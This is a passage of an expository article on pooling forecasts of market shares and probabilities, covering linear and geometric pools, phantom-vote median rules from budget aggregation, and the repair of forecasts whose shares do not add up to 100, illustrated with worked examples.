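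Merging categories changes the geometric pool because it hides disagreement. Forecaster 3 differed from the other two by a factor of four on "everyone else" but by a factor of only about two on the merged category, so disagreement lowers the geometric average less after merging. An organiser could raise company A's figure by listing the small buyers separately.

Most writers therefore consider it an advantage of the linear pool that merging doesn't change its result. Pettigrew describes proofs by McConway in 1981 and Wagner in 1982 of a theorem about the probabilities of events, much like the one above. Kyburg and Pittarelli disagree that this is an advantage. They argue that the separate forecasts contain more information than the merged ones, and that a rule which gives the same answer either way must waste the extra information.

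### Updating on news

The advantage reverses when the numbers are probabilities and news arrives. Suppose the three forecasters are predicting which buyer will install the most compute. Company A then announces a large supply contract, which is twice as likely if A will come first as if it won't. Each forecaster updates by doubling the probability of A and rescaling, so A rises to 66.7%, 46.2% and 33.3%, which average 48.7%. But if the organiser averages the original forecasts and then updates, A's probability is 50%.

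With the geometric pool, A ends up at 50.2% whichever step comes first. Statisticians call a rule with this property *externally Bayesian*. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), the geometric pool has this property whenever its weights add up to 1, and it is the only externally Bayesian rule in which the pooled figure for an outcome depends, before rescaling, only on the forecasts for that outcome. This result is a counterpart of the allocation theorem.

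*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports a proof that no formula can both survive merging and be externally Bayesian. (Copying a single forecaster does both, but that is hardly pooling.)

The order of pooling and updating matters for the linear pool only if the weights stay fixed. Forecaster 1 was the most confident that A would win, and so was the least surprised by the announcement of the contract. The forecasters' implied probabilities of the announcement are in the ratio 1.5 to 1.3 to 1.2. If the organiser changes the weights to match this ratio, to 37.5%, 32.5% and 30%, the average of the updated forecasts is also 50%. A linear pool can therefore be consistent if the organiser rewards forecasters for predicting the news, though few organisers do this.

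The argument about updating doesn't apply directly to a point forecast of market shares. Forecaster 1's 50% for A is then a mean share, and multiplying mean shares by the likelihood of a piece of news has no justification, because updating requires a full distribution over splits. Merging matters just as much for shares as for probabilities, because the mean share of two companies together is the sum of their mean shares. The linear pool is therefore the better default for expected shares, while either pool can be reasonable for the probabilities of exclusive outcomes.

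A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that, under certain conditions, the linear pool of different calibrated forecasts is too spread out, or underconfident. If two forecasters each reach 80% from different evidence, their average is 80%, but someone with both sets of evidence might justifiably reach 90%. The geometric pool does not solve this, since it also gives 80%.

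### Ratios, independence and zeros

Forecasters 1, 2 and 3 expect company A to install 2, 0.75 and 0.8 times as much as company B. In the geometric pool, the ratio of A to B is the geometric average of these three ratios, 1.06, regardless of the forecasts for the other buyers. In the linear pool, it is 1.11. If Forecaster 3 cut "everyone else" from 40% to 10% and raised the other three shares in proportion, the linear pool's ratio would fall to 1.07, even though no forecaster had changed their own ratio of A to B.

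The geometric pool therefore appeals to people who think that only the ratios between shares are meaningful. It also suits an analyst who may later leave a part out, because removing a part and rescaling gives the same result before or after pooling. With the linear pool, the order changes the result slightly, so removing "everyone else" and rescaling puts A at 40.7% in one order and 41.7% in the other.

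Kyburg and Pittarelli raise a similar complaint about probabilities. Suppose two experts agree that the tosses of a coin are independent, but one puts the chance of heads at 10% and the other at 50%. For two heads in a row they give 1% and 25%, so the linear pool gives 13%. But the linear pool gives a 30% chance of heads on a single toss, which would make the chance of two heads 9% if the tosses were independent. The geometric pool keeps the tosses independent, with a 25% chance of heads on a single toss and 6.25% for two in a row.

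However, the linear pool's answer makes sense if the organiser thinks either expert may be right. A head on the first toss is then evidence for the expert who said 50%, which makes a second head more likely. Whether the organiser should preserve the experts' agreement that the tosses are independent depends on whether they disagree about something the first toss could give evidence about.

The geometric pool's main weakness is that it multiplies the forecasts, so a single zero makes the pooled share zero. If Forecaster 1 gives 60%, 25%, 15% and 0%, the pooled share for "everyone else" is zero, although Forecaster 3 expects 40%. The other shares become 41.9%, 37.1% and 21.0%. The linear pool still gives "everyone else" 16.7%.

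Tiny shares matter almost as much. If Forecaster 1 instead gives "everyone else" 1%, taking the point from A, the geometric pool gives "everyone else" 8.6%. If Forecaster 1 gives it 0.1%, the pooled share falls to 4.2%. The linear pool hardly changes, giving 17.0% in the first case and 16.7% in the second. Most people can't distinguish between 1% and 0.1% in a market forecast, but the choice changes the geometric pool's result by a factor of about two.

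The veto can be right when the numbers are probabilities and one forecaster has proof that an outcome is impossible. If Forecaster 1 knows that a new law excludes small buyers, zero is the correct answer, and averaging it with uninformed forecasts gives a figure that is too high. But a zero more often comes from rounding or inattention. Organisers who use the geometric pool should set a minimum share, such as half a percent, before they see the forecasts, because the minimum they choose affects the result.

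Some statisticians object to choosing a rule by its formal properties. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* recounts the argument, made by Lindley and by Genest and Zidek, that a pooled forecast isn't any single person's belief and so need not behave like one. *Coherent combination of experts' opinions* (1995) instead takes a Bayesian approach, in which the person pooling the forecasts starts with their own joint distribution for what the experts will say and uses only a formula consistent with it.

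This draws attention to how the forecasters' information overlaps, which all the rules above leave out. If Forecasters 1 and 3 both took their 25% for company B from the same analyst, their agreement counts for little more than one opinion. But the organiser needs a believable joint distribution, which usually requires a long record of past forecasts.

### Medians that do add up

An organiser who worries about extreme forecasts may still want something like a median. Research on public budgets has produced medians that add up to the total without rescaling. In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) consider a city that asks each resident to propose a complete split of some money. They pool the proposals by adding artificial votes, called phantoms, to the real ones.

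The idea comes from a theorem that Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 about choosing a single number. With $n$ voters, one adds $n + 1$ phantom votes at fixed positions and takes the median of all $2n + 1$ numbers. This also works for a split with two parts, but with three or more the medians needn't add up to the total. Freeman and colleagues solve this by starting all the phantoms at zero and raising them together, at the same positions for every part, until the medians add up to 100. The sum of the medians grows continuously from zero to more than 100, so it must reach 100 at some point, and there is only one possible result.

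The *Independent Markets* version always spaces the phantoms evenly. Three forecasters need four phantoms, at 0, $s$, $2s$ and $3s$, each capped at 100. The median is the fourth-largest of the seven numbers.

| Phantom votes | A | B | C | Everyone else | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 70 |
| 0, 15, 30, 45 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 85 |
| 0, 20, 40, 60 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 95 |
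| 0, 25, 50, 75 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 100 |
| 0, 30, 60, 90 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 110 |

In the row that adds up to 100, for example, the seven numbers for "everyone else" are 0, 10, 10, 25, 40, 50 and 75, and the fourth is 25. The pooled split is 30, 25, 20 and 25, and every share is closer to 25% than in the linear pool of 33.3, 30, 16.7 and 20. Freeman and colleagues noticed the same drift towards an equal split in simulations.

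They also prove that Independent Markets gives the same result as a simple voting game. Each participant has one credit for each part and can spend any fraction of it, and each part's share is proportional to the total credits spent on it. The results match when nobody can get an outcome they prefer by changing only their own spending. In the running example, Forecaster 1 spends a whole credit on A, Forecaster 3 spends one on "everyone else", and Forecaster 2 spends one on B, 0.2 on A and 0.8 on C. The totals for A, B, C and "everyone else" are 1.2, 1, 0.8 and 1, which give shares of 30, 25, 20 and 25.

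### Why honesty is the best strategy

Phantom votes are meant to remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose Forecaster 1 wants the published figures to be as close as possible to 50, 25, 15 and 10, measured by the sum of the absolute differences. The linear pool of honest reports is 33.3 points away. If Forecaster 1 reports 100% for company A, the linear pool becomes 50, 21.7, 11.7 and 16.7, which is only 13.3 points away. Under Independent Markets, the same lie leaves the result unchanged at 30, 25, 20 and 25.

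Other lies do change the result, but they never help. Forecaster 2 honestly reports 30, 40, 20 and 10, which is 30 points away from the pooled split, and might be tempted to report 100% for company B. The effect has two stages:

1. With the phantoms held at 0, 25, 50 and 75, the medians become 25, 25, 15 and 25. A and C each fall by 5 points, away from Forecaster 2's real opinion, so the distance rises to 40. A false report can move a median only away from the voter's real position or leave it where it is.
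2. The medians now add up to 90, so the phantoms must rise until 10 points have returned. The result is 28.3, 28.3, 15 and 28.3. Even if all 10 points had moved the result towards Forecaster 2's opinion, they would only have made up for the first stage. In fact A and B move closer and "everyone else" moves further away, and the final distance is 36.7.

Freeman and colleagues prove that this holds for every rule with moving phantoms, so they call these rules incentive compatible. The term in later papers is *truthful*.

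The proof depends on how the participants measure distance. Forecaster 2's lie raised company B's pooled share from 25 to 28.3, closer to the honest forecast of 40. A forecaster who owned stock in B and cared only about that figure would tell the lie. Freeman and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2023), in *Project-Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Budget Aggregation*, stress that truthfulness depends on participants adding up absolute differences, with every part counting equally. Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2022), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees*, warn that truthfulness fails for more general preferences.

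### The price of truthfulness

Truthful rules can give results far from the average. Suppose half of the forecasters give company A 100% and the other half give 25% to each of four parts, including A. The linear pool gives A 62.5%, but Freeman and Schmidt-Kraepelin show that every moving-phantom rule returns 25% for each part. If the first half had seen signed contracts and the second half knew nothing about the market, the moving-phantom rules would discard the only useful information.

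de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, looked for a way around this. They found truthful rules outside the moving-phantom class. Some of these take the result of a moving-phantom rule, cap the largest share at a threshold and divide the surplus equally among the other parts. But they also proved that no truthful rule can guarantee a smaller worst-case gap from the average, as long as it is continuous and treats all participants and all parts alike. With four parts the worst-case gap is at least 37.5 points on a single part.

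Independent Markets can also give a part a share outside the range of its forecasts. When one participant proposes 80%, 20% and 0% and another proposes 80%, 0% and 20%, it returns 60%, 20% and 20%, although both proposed 80% for the first part. The linear pool gives 80%, 10% and 10%.

Researchers have since designed better phantoms:

- The *utilitarian* rule, which Freeman and colleagues also analyse, moves the phantoms from 0 to 100 one at a time. It minimises the total distance from all the participants' proposals, but it favours majorities. If 100 people want everything to go to one project and 99 want everything to go to another, the first project gets all the money. Independent Markets would split it almost equally. In the running example the two rules agree.
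- The *Piecewise Uniform* rule, from Caragiannis and colleagues, stays closer to the average than Independent Markets does in the worst case with three parts.
- The *Ladder* rule, from Freeman and Schmidt-Kraepelin, never gives a part more than 25 points above its average, or more than 50 points below it. With many participants and many parts, Independent Markets can fall short by nearly 100.
- The *UtilProp* rule comes from Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation*. When every participant wants to give everything to one part, it matches the average. Among the moving-phantom rules that do so, it always has the greatest total overlap with the participants' proposals.

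When budgets must come in whole units, rounding can again let participants gain by misreporting. Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke (2025) found this in *Discrete Budget Aggregation* when they rounded the results of Independent Markets with standard methods for allocating seats in a parliament. Moving the phantoms in whole steps avoids the problem if participants also report whole numbers.

### Budget preferences and forecasts

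All these rules were designed to combine preferences. A resident who proposes 40% for schools is saying what the city should do, and has a reason to exaggerate if the final figure looks too low. A forecaster who gives company A 50% is saying what will probably happen. If the organiser pays forecasters for the accuracy of their own forecasts, they gain nothing by pulling the pool towards their numbers, so a truthful rule isn't needed to stop them exaggerating. None of the proofs above shows that the pooled split will be close to the outcome.

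Forecasters, like people dividing a budget, may have a stake in the result. Companies that contribute to an industry forecast may want it to make them look good, and analysts may want the published consensus to be close to their own view. Caragiannis and colleagues describe an experiment by Puppe and Rollmann in which people dividing a budget tended to make extreme proposals when the organisers used the mean. With rescaled medians, people were often sincere, even though they could sometimes gain by misreporting under that rule. For a panel with an interest in the result, a median-like rule may therefore be worth some loss of information, and the rescaled median might be enough to discourage exaggeration.

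Phantom votes can also pool beliefs directly. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) applies them to the probability that a quantity falls at or below each level. The phantoms sit at fixed positions set by the experts' weights. The outcomes must have a natural order, so the method could pool full forecasts of company A's share, which runs from 0 to 100, but not forecasts of which company will come first.

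## Repairing a forecast that does not add up

The pooling rules in the last section all started from coherent splits. Forecaster 4's row of 45, 35, 25 and 15 adds up to 120, so it needs a repair, which statisticians call *coherentization*. Pettigrew suggests the natural principle of choosing the coherent forecast most similar to the original. Applying it requires a measure of similarity, and different measures give different splits.

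### Subtracting or rescaling

The most familiar measure is squared distance, the sum of the squared changes to the parts. Forecaster 4's changes must add up to minus 20, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. If A fell by 6 points and B by 4, their squares would add up to 52, compared with 50 if both fell by 5. Each part therefore loses 5 points, leaving 40, 30, 20 and 10. In general, *additive repair* subtracts $E/n$ from every part, where $E$ is the excess and $n$ is the number of parts.

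Another common measure is the generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence, which comes from information theory. For a forecast $f$ and a split $g$ it is

$$\sum_i \left( g_i \ln\frac{g_i}{f_i} - g_i + f_i \right).$$

When the $g_i$ must add up to a fixed total, this sum is smallest if $\ln(g_i/f_i)$ is the same for every part, so all the parts shrink by the same factor. *Proportional repair* therefore multiplies Forecaster 4's numbers by 100/120, which gives 37.5, 29.2, 20.8 and 12.5. The divergence from $f$ to $g$ differs from the divergence from $g$ to $f$, but Pettigrew shows that both lead to this repair.

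Additive repair keeps the differences between parts, so A stays 10 points ahead of B, while proportional repair keeps the ratios. The choice matters most for small parts. "Everyone else" loses a third of its share under additive repair and a sixth under proportional repair.

Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2026) connect the two rules in *Billions-Scale Forecast Reconciliation*. If each squared change is divided by the original forecast and the total is held fixed, the nearest split is the proportional one. A change of 5 points then counts three times as much for "everyone else", at 15, as for A, at 45. In their experiments they divide by the square of the forecast, which amounts to measuring percentage changes and takes even more from the large parts. For probabilities of exclusive outcomes, *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) justifies a version of the Kullback-Leibler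 divergence that also counts the probability that each event doesn't happen. Minimising this divergence multiplies the odds of every outcome by the same factor, about 0.77 for Forecaster 4.

| Repair | A | B | C | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| Additive | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Same factor on the odds | 38.5 | 29.2 | 20.3 | 11.9 |
| Proportional | 37.5 | 29.2 | 20.8 | 12.5 |
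| Smallest squared percentage changes | 35.1 | 29.0 | 22.0 | 13.9 |

Additive and proportional repair can differ more when the original sum is far from the total. In Pettigrew's example, the epidemiologist Amira gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. Additive repair raises these to 0.7 and 0.3, and proportional repair raises them to 0.83 and 0.17. With two outcomes, additive repair gives the less extreme answer if the original probabilities add up to less than 1, and proportional repair does if they add up to more.

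The result of additive repair also depends on how the organiser divides the list. If Forecaster 4 had named three small buyers with 5% each instead of giving "everyone else" 15%, each of the six parts would lose 3.3 points. A would end up with 41.7% instead of 40%, and the small buyers would have 5% in total instead of 10%. Proportional repair gives the same answer for both lists. It also leaves a zero at zero, whereas additive repair turns 50, 30, 0 and 0 into 55, 35, 5 and 5.

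Additive repair suits a forecaster whose errors are about as large, in points, on small parts as on big ones. Proportional repair is more sensible if errors are usually smaller on small parts. An analyst can use a record of past errors to estimate the weights instead of guessing, as a later section explains.

### Shares that turn negative

Subtracting the same amount from every part can push a small part below zero. Suppose a forecaster gives 70, 40, 28 and 2, which add up to 140 instead of 100. Additive repair subtracts 10 from each and leaves 60, 30, 18 and −8. These add up to 100, but no company can have a share of −8%.

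The nearest split with no negative share sets the last part to zero. The other three add up to 138, so they must lose 38 points in total, or 12.7 each. The result is 57.3, 27.3, 15.3 and 0. Proportional repair gives 50, 28.6, 20 and 1.4. It never produces a negative share, because it multiplies every part by a positive number.

Setting one part to zero can push another below zero. For example, a forecast of 70, 57, 11 and 2 exceeds a total of 100 by 40. Subtracting 10 from each part makes only the last one negative. If that part is set to zero instead, the other three must lose 38 points between them, or about 12.7 each, but the third part is only 11. Both small parts must therefore become zero, and the first two lose 13.5 each, which leaves 56.5 and 43.5.

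Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, give a short proof of a method that finds the right set of zeros without trial and error:

1. Sort the parts from largest to smallest.
2. For each position $j$ in the list, calculate the equal change that would make the first $j$ parts alone add up to 100, and check whether the $j$th part would still be positive.
3. Find the last position that passes. Apply its change to all the parts and set any negative results to zero.

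In the first example, the changes for the four positions are +30, −5, −12.7 and −10. At the fourth position, 2 minus 10 is negative, so the method uses the third change, −12.7.

A quicker method is to do the ordinary repair and then replace negative numbers with zero. *Enhancements in cross-temporal forecast reconciliation, with an application to solar irradiance forecasts* (2022) calls this "set-negative-to-zero". It works when the total can change, because the analyst can add up the parts again. For a split, it gives 60, 30, 18 and 0, which add up to 108, so the forecast needs a second repair. The solar study notes that forecasts that were right on average before this step won't be right on average after it. The same is true of the exact method, since both raise the negative numbers and leave no negative errors to cancel out the positive ones.

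The exact method gets slow for very large problems. Wang and colleagues repaired about 4.2 billion retail demand forecasts that had to satisfy 47,213 constraints. The formula that allows negative numbers took 17 minutes, while two methods that remove almost all the negative values took about 6.5 and 8 hours. Repairing a split with only a few parts takes no noticeable time.

### Why repair improves the score

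Repair can do more than tidy up the numbers. The betting argument showed that incoherent prices guarantee a loss of money, and there is a parallel theorem about accuracy. It uses *Bregman divergences*, a family that includes both of the measures above. Each member comes from a curve $\varphi$ that bends upwards everywhere, and the divergence from $x$ to $f$ is

$$D(x, f) = \sum_i \left[ \varphi(x_i) - \varphi(f_i) - \varphi'(f_i)(x_i - f_i) \right].$$

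Each term is the height of the curve at $x_i$ above its tangent line at $f_i$. The curve $\varphi(x) = x^2$ gives squared distance, and $\varphi(x) = x \ln x - x$ gives the generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $x$ is the outcome and $f$ is the forecast, $D(x, f)$ also works as a penalty for inaccuracy.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues prove the theorem for probabilities of events in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). As Pettigrew states it, if $g$ is the coherent forecast nearest to an incoherent one by some Bregman divergence, then $g$ has a lower penalty than the incoherent forecast by that divergence, whichever outcome occurs. Predd and colleagues also prove that no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every case, so a second repair can't guarantee a further gain.

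The proof rests on an inequality that generalizes Pythagoras's theorem. For every split $x$,

$$D(x, f) \ge D(x, g) + D(g, f).$$

To prove it, imagine moving a small step from $g$ towards $x$. An average of two splits is also a split, so the new point is coherent, and it can't be nearer to $f$ than $g$ is. The divergence from $f$ therefore can't fall at the start of the step, which means that

$$\sum_i \left( \varphi'(g_i) - \varphi'(f_i) \right)(x_i - g_i) \ge 0.$$

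Expanding the three divergences shows that $D(x, f) - D(x, g) - D(g, f)$ equals this sum, so the inequality holds. Since $f$ is incoherent, $D(g, f)$ is positive, so the repaired forecast $g$ has a lower penalty than $f$.

The theorem covers forecasts of market shares as well as forecasts of which company will come first, because the proof allows the outcome $x$ to be 47, 28, 12 and 13 as well as 100, 0, 0 and 0. The result for shares also follows directly from the result for outcomes in which one part takes everything. The terms $\varphi(x_i)$ cancel in $D(x, f) - D(x, g)$, so the gain from repair is linear in $x$. Every split is a weighted average of those outcomes, so its gain is the same weighted average of their gains. If all of their gains are positive, so is the gain for the split.

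The one exception is a forecast that gives zero to a part that ends up with a positive share. Its penalty under the Kullback-Leibler measure is infinite, and it stays infinite after proportional repair, which keeps the zero. Predd and colleagues deal with this by mixing a small amount of the excluded outcomes into the repaired forecast.

### How much accuracy a repair buys

For squared error, the size of the gain follows from a few lines of algebra. Let $e_i = f_i - x_i$ be the original error on part $i$. As the first section showed, these errors add up to the excess $E$. Additive repair lowers every error by $E/n$, so the new total is

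$$\sum_i \left( e_i - \frac{E}{n} \right)^2 = \sum_i e_i^2 - \frac{2E}{n} \sum_i e_i + \frac{E^2}{n} = \sum_i e_i^2 - \frac{E^2}{n}.$$

The repair reduces the squared error by exactly the excess squared divided by the number of parts, whatever the outcome. For Forecaster 4 the reduction is 400/4, or 100 squared points. The squared error falls from 226 to 126 if the outcome is 47, 28, 12 and 13, and from 5,100 to 5,000 if A takes the whole market. *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gives the same decomposition for time series, in which the original squared error is the repaired forecast's squared error plus the squared size of the adjustment.

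The formula holds only if no share turns negative. If one does, the gain is larger than $E^2/n$, because the nearest split without negative shares is further from the forecast. For the forecast of 70, 40, 28 and 2, the formula gives 400, but the gain from moving to 57.3, 27.3, 15.3 and 0 is at least 485. The gain rises by about 21 for every point that "everyone else" actually gets, because those points come from companies whose original forecasts were much too high.

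Repairing a small excess barely improves accuracy, because the gain depends on the square of the excess. Suppose a forecaster's errors on four parts are typically about 10 points, so their squares add up to about 400. Removing an excess of 20 points cuts that total by a quarter, but removing an excess of 4 points cuts it by only 1%. For probabilities, an excess of 0.04 over four outcomes adds 0.0004 to the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared errors. By comparison, a forecaster who knows nothing and gives each outcome 25% scores 0.75.

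The gain also shrinks as the number of parts grows. If the errors on the parts are independent, equally large and zero on average, the expected value of $E^2$ is $n$ times the variance of one error, so repair removes on average $1/n$ of the total squared error, which is a quarter with four parts and a twentieth with twenty. Repair helps more when a forecaster overestimates every part, as people may do when they consider each one alone. A later section compares these figures with the measured effect on AI forecasters.

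The gain from proportional repair under its own measure also does not depend on the outcome. It is $100(s - 1 - \ln s)$ on the percentage scale, where $s$ is the ratio of the forecast's sum to the true total. For Forecaster 4, $s$ is 1.2, so the gain is about 1.8.

### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem concerns the total error over all the parts, so the forecast for a single part can get worse. If the outcome is 47, 28, 12 and 13, additive repair moves company A's forecast from 45 to 40 and increases its error from 2 points to 7.

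The guarantee also requires the repair and the score to match. The table gives the penalties for Forecaster 4's forecast under two outcomes, where lower is better.

| Outcome | Measure | No repair | Additive | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 20, 5, 5 | Squared error | 1,350 | 1,250 | 1,447 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | Kullback-Leibler | 9.7 | 12.2 | 7.9 |

In each row, the repair that doesn't match the measure is worse than no repair. The theorem does not cover the ordinary logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. A forecaster can improve that score by raising every probability at once, so it rewards forecasts that add up to too much. The generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence avoids this by adding the sum of the forecasts to the penalty.

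Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*, explains that repairs that weight the parts by past errors are certain to help only under a score with the same weights. Under plain squared error, the repaired forecast can be worse than the original for some outcomes, although it does better on average if the forecasts are unbiased and the weights are correct.

The philosopher Aaron Bronfman used this dependence on the score to object to the argument that incoherence is irrational. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes it, different scores may recommend different replacements, and a replacement that is safe under one score may be risky under another. Someone who doesn't know which score is right might then reasonably keep the incoherent forecast.

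No split is certain to beat Forecaster 4's original forecast under both squared error and the Kullback-Leibler measure. A split is certain to improve on it under the Kullback-Leibler measure only if it cuts no part by more than about 18%. B, C and "everyone else" must then keep at least 28.7, 20.5 and 12.3, which leaves at most 38.6 for A. But if A takes the whole market, the split's squared error is at least 5,161, compared with 5,100 for the original. An organiser who has already chosen a score can ignore this problem and should choose the repair that suits that score.

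Finally, the proof works only if averages of coherent forecasts are also coherent. This is true of splits but not of constraints that involve products or powers. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so its square is always 1. The best separate forecasts are 0 for the quantity and 1 for the square, which are incoherent because 0 squared is not 1. The nearest coherent pairs are about 0.71 and 0.5, or −0.71 and 0.5. Moving to either pair raises the expected squared error from 1 to 1.75.

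Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025), in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, prove that repair still always helps if the curved set of coherent forecasts bends away from the original forecast. They also show that the best separate forecasts can fall systematically on the side it bends toward, as they do here. Analysts who forecast shares, a total and dollar amounts together face a curved constraint, because each amount is a share times the total.

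### What the excess can reveal

An excess may be evidence that one particular number is wrong, but a mechanical repair spreads it over all the parts. The philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson give the example of a trick coin whose chance of heads, on the evidence, is 0.7. A person gives heads 0.7 and tails 0.6, and additive repair changes these to 0.55 and 0.45. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, every forecast that is certain to beat the original on the Brier score also moves heads away from 0.7, the only number in the original forecast that the evidence supports.

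The obvious correction is to keep 0.7 for heads and cut tails to 0.3. This makes the score worse if the coin lands tails, raising the penalty from 0.65 to 0.98. But with a 0.7 chance of heads, the expected penalty is 0.42, compared with 0.465 for additive repair and 0.51 for the original forecast. Easwaran and Fitelson use the example to question whether a guaranteed improvement makes the original forecast irrational, and Pettigrew and Joyce have replied in defence of the argument. For someone who only wants an accurate forecast, using the evidence gives the lowest expected penalty of the three.

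Similar mistakes can happen in market forecasts. Suppose company B rents some of its chips from company A, and Forecaster 4 counted those chips, worth 20 points, for both companies. If they belong only to A, the right repair takes all 20 points from B and leaves 45, 15, 25 and 15. If the outcome is then 46, 16, 23 and 15, the squared error falls from 366 to 6. Additive repair reduces the error by only the guaranteed 100, to 266.

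A sum below 100 can also have a specific cause. A forecaster who gives 40, 25 and 15 to the three named companies, and nothing to anyone else, may have forgotten the small buyers. In that case the missing 20 points belong to the small buyers, but proportional repair would give them to the three companies, raising their shares to 50, 31.25 and 18.75. Organisers should show forecasters the sum and ask them to find the mistake before applying a formula, especially when the sum is well over 100.

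## Pooling forecasters who are inconsistent or answer only some questions

A panel may include forecasters who disagree, forecasters whose numbers don't add up and forecasters who leave some parts blank. In the running example, Forecasters 1, 2 and 3 gave coherent splits, but Forecaster 4's row adds up to 120. The organiser can repair Forecaster 4's row and then pool all four, or pool the rows as they stand and repair the result. The organiser can also do both in one step by finding the split closest to all four rows. These three procedures can give different answers.

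### Repair first or pool first

Pettigrew studies the problem using the two epidemiologists from the first section, Amira (0.5 and 0.1) and Benito (0.2 and 0.6). Proportional repair changes Amira's numbers to 83% and 17% and Benito's to 25% and 75%, and averaging these with equal weights gives 54% and 46%. If the organiser instead averages the original numbers first, both outcomes get 35%, and rescaling gives 50% each.

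The table shows the pooled chance of a pandemic in 2019 for each combination of methods, in percent.

| Repair | Pool | Repair first | Pool first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Linear | 50 | 50 |
| Proportional | Geometric | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| Proportional | Linear | 54.2 | 50 |
| Additive | Geometric | 50 | 56.4 |

Pettigrew proves that the pattern is general. The linear pool commutes with additive repair, meaning that the order makes no difference, because the excess of the average forecast is the average of the forecasters' excesses. The geometric pool commutes with proportional repair because multiplying all of one forecaster's numbers by a constant multiplies every geometric average by a common factor, which the final rescaling removes. The linear pool doesn't commute with proportional repair, and the geometric pool doesn't commute with additive repair.

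The linear pool and proportional repair disagree because scaling last changes the forecasters' weights. If forecaster $i$ has weight $w_i$ and gives shares $f_{ij}$ that add up to $s_i$, then

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i f_{ij}}{\sum_i w_i s_i} = \sum_i \left( \frac{w_i s_i}{\sum_k w_k s_k} \right) \frac{f_{ij}}{s_i}.$$

The left side is the rescaled average of the forecasts. The right side is an average of the rescaled forecasts, with each forecaster's weight proportional to $w_i s_i$. Amira's numbers add up to 0.6 and Benito's to 0.8, so rescaling after averaging gives Benito four sevenths of the weight.

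In the running example, scaling last gives Forecaster 4 a weight of 28.6% and each of the other forecasters 23.8%. This changes no share in the pool by more than 0.3 points. But Forecaster 4 might have misread the question and estimated the largest share each buyer could plausibly reach, giving numbers that add up to 300. Scaling last would then give Forecaster 4 half of the total weight.

Additive repair also stops commuting with averaging when a share would fall below zero, because Pettigrew's formula for it doesn't prevent negative shares. The nearest split without negative shares to the previous section's forecast of 70, 40, 28 and 2 is 57.3, 27.3, 15.3 and 0. Averaging that split with Forecaster 1's row gives 53.7, 26.2, 15.2 and 5. Averaging the original numbers first gives 60, 32.5, 21.5 and 6, and subtracting 5 from each leaves 55, 27.5, 16.5 and 1. "Everyone else" therefore gets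 5% if the repair comes first and 1% if the averaging does.

### Doing both in one step

The one-step method chooses the split with the smallest weighted average distance from all the forecasts. With squared distance and no negative shares, it gives the same result as the linear pool and additive repair in either order. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the split to the forecasts, it gives the geometric pool. With the same divergence measured from the forecasts to the split, it averages the forecasts and then rescales them, which gives Amira and Benito 50% each way.

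Pettigrew also shows that these pairings are the only ones of their kind. For a Bregman divergence with curve $\varphi$, measured from the split to the forecasts, the one-step result $g$ is the split for which

$$\varphi'(g_j) - \sum_i w_i \varphi'(f_{ij})$$

is the same for every part $j$. If the organiser uses the linear pool and then repairs it, the quantity that must be the same for every part is

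$$\varphi'(g_j) - \varphi'\left(\sum_i w_i f_{ij}\right).$$

The two conditions agree for all possible forecasts only if $\varphi'$ of an average is always the average of the $\varphi'$ values. Then $\varphi'$ must be a straight line, and the divergence is a multiple of squared distance. By a similar argument, $\varphi'$ must be a logarithm for the geometric pool, which gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Every other Bregman divergence has its own matching pool, which averages the values of $\varphi'$ instead of the forecasts.

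### Whether the procedures ought to agree

Pettigrew argues that repairing first, pooling first and the one-step method should give the same numbers. If they give different numbers and there is no principled reason to prefer one method, the organiser can't justify the choice or any decision that depends on it. An organiser who accepts this argument and already uses the linear pool must also use additive repair.

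Pettigrew accepts that the cause of the incoherence might sometimes justify repairing forecasts before pooling them, or pooling them first, but he finds two arguments for choosing one order over the other weak. The first is that repair should come first because incoherent forecasts are worth little until they are repaired. He answers that the final forecast is coherent in either case, and that nothing suggests it will be worse if the repair comes last. The second is that when a forecaster has thought about each part separately, pooling should come first to keep the answers separate for as long as possible. He answers that thinking about the parts separately is what caused the mistake.

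For market shares, an organiser who doesn't want the list of parts to affect the forecast can combine the linear pool with proportional repair. With either method, merging two parts beforehand gives the same result as merging them afterwards, which isn't true of additive repair. The order of pooling and repair still matters, but only because averaging first gives more weight to forecasters whose numbers add up to more. It is hard to see why they should have more weight, so each forecaster's numbers should be rescaled before averaging.

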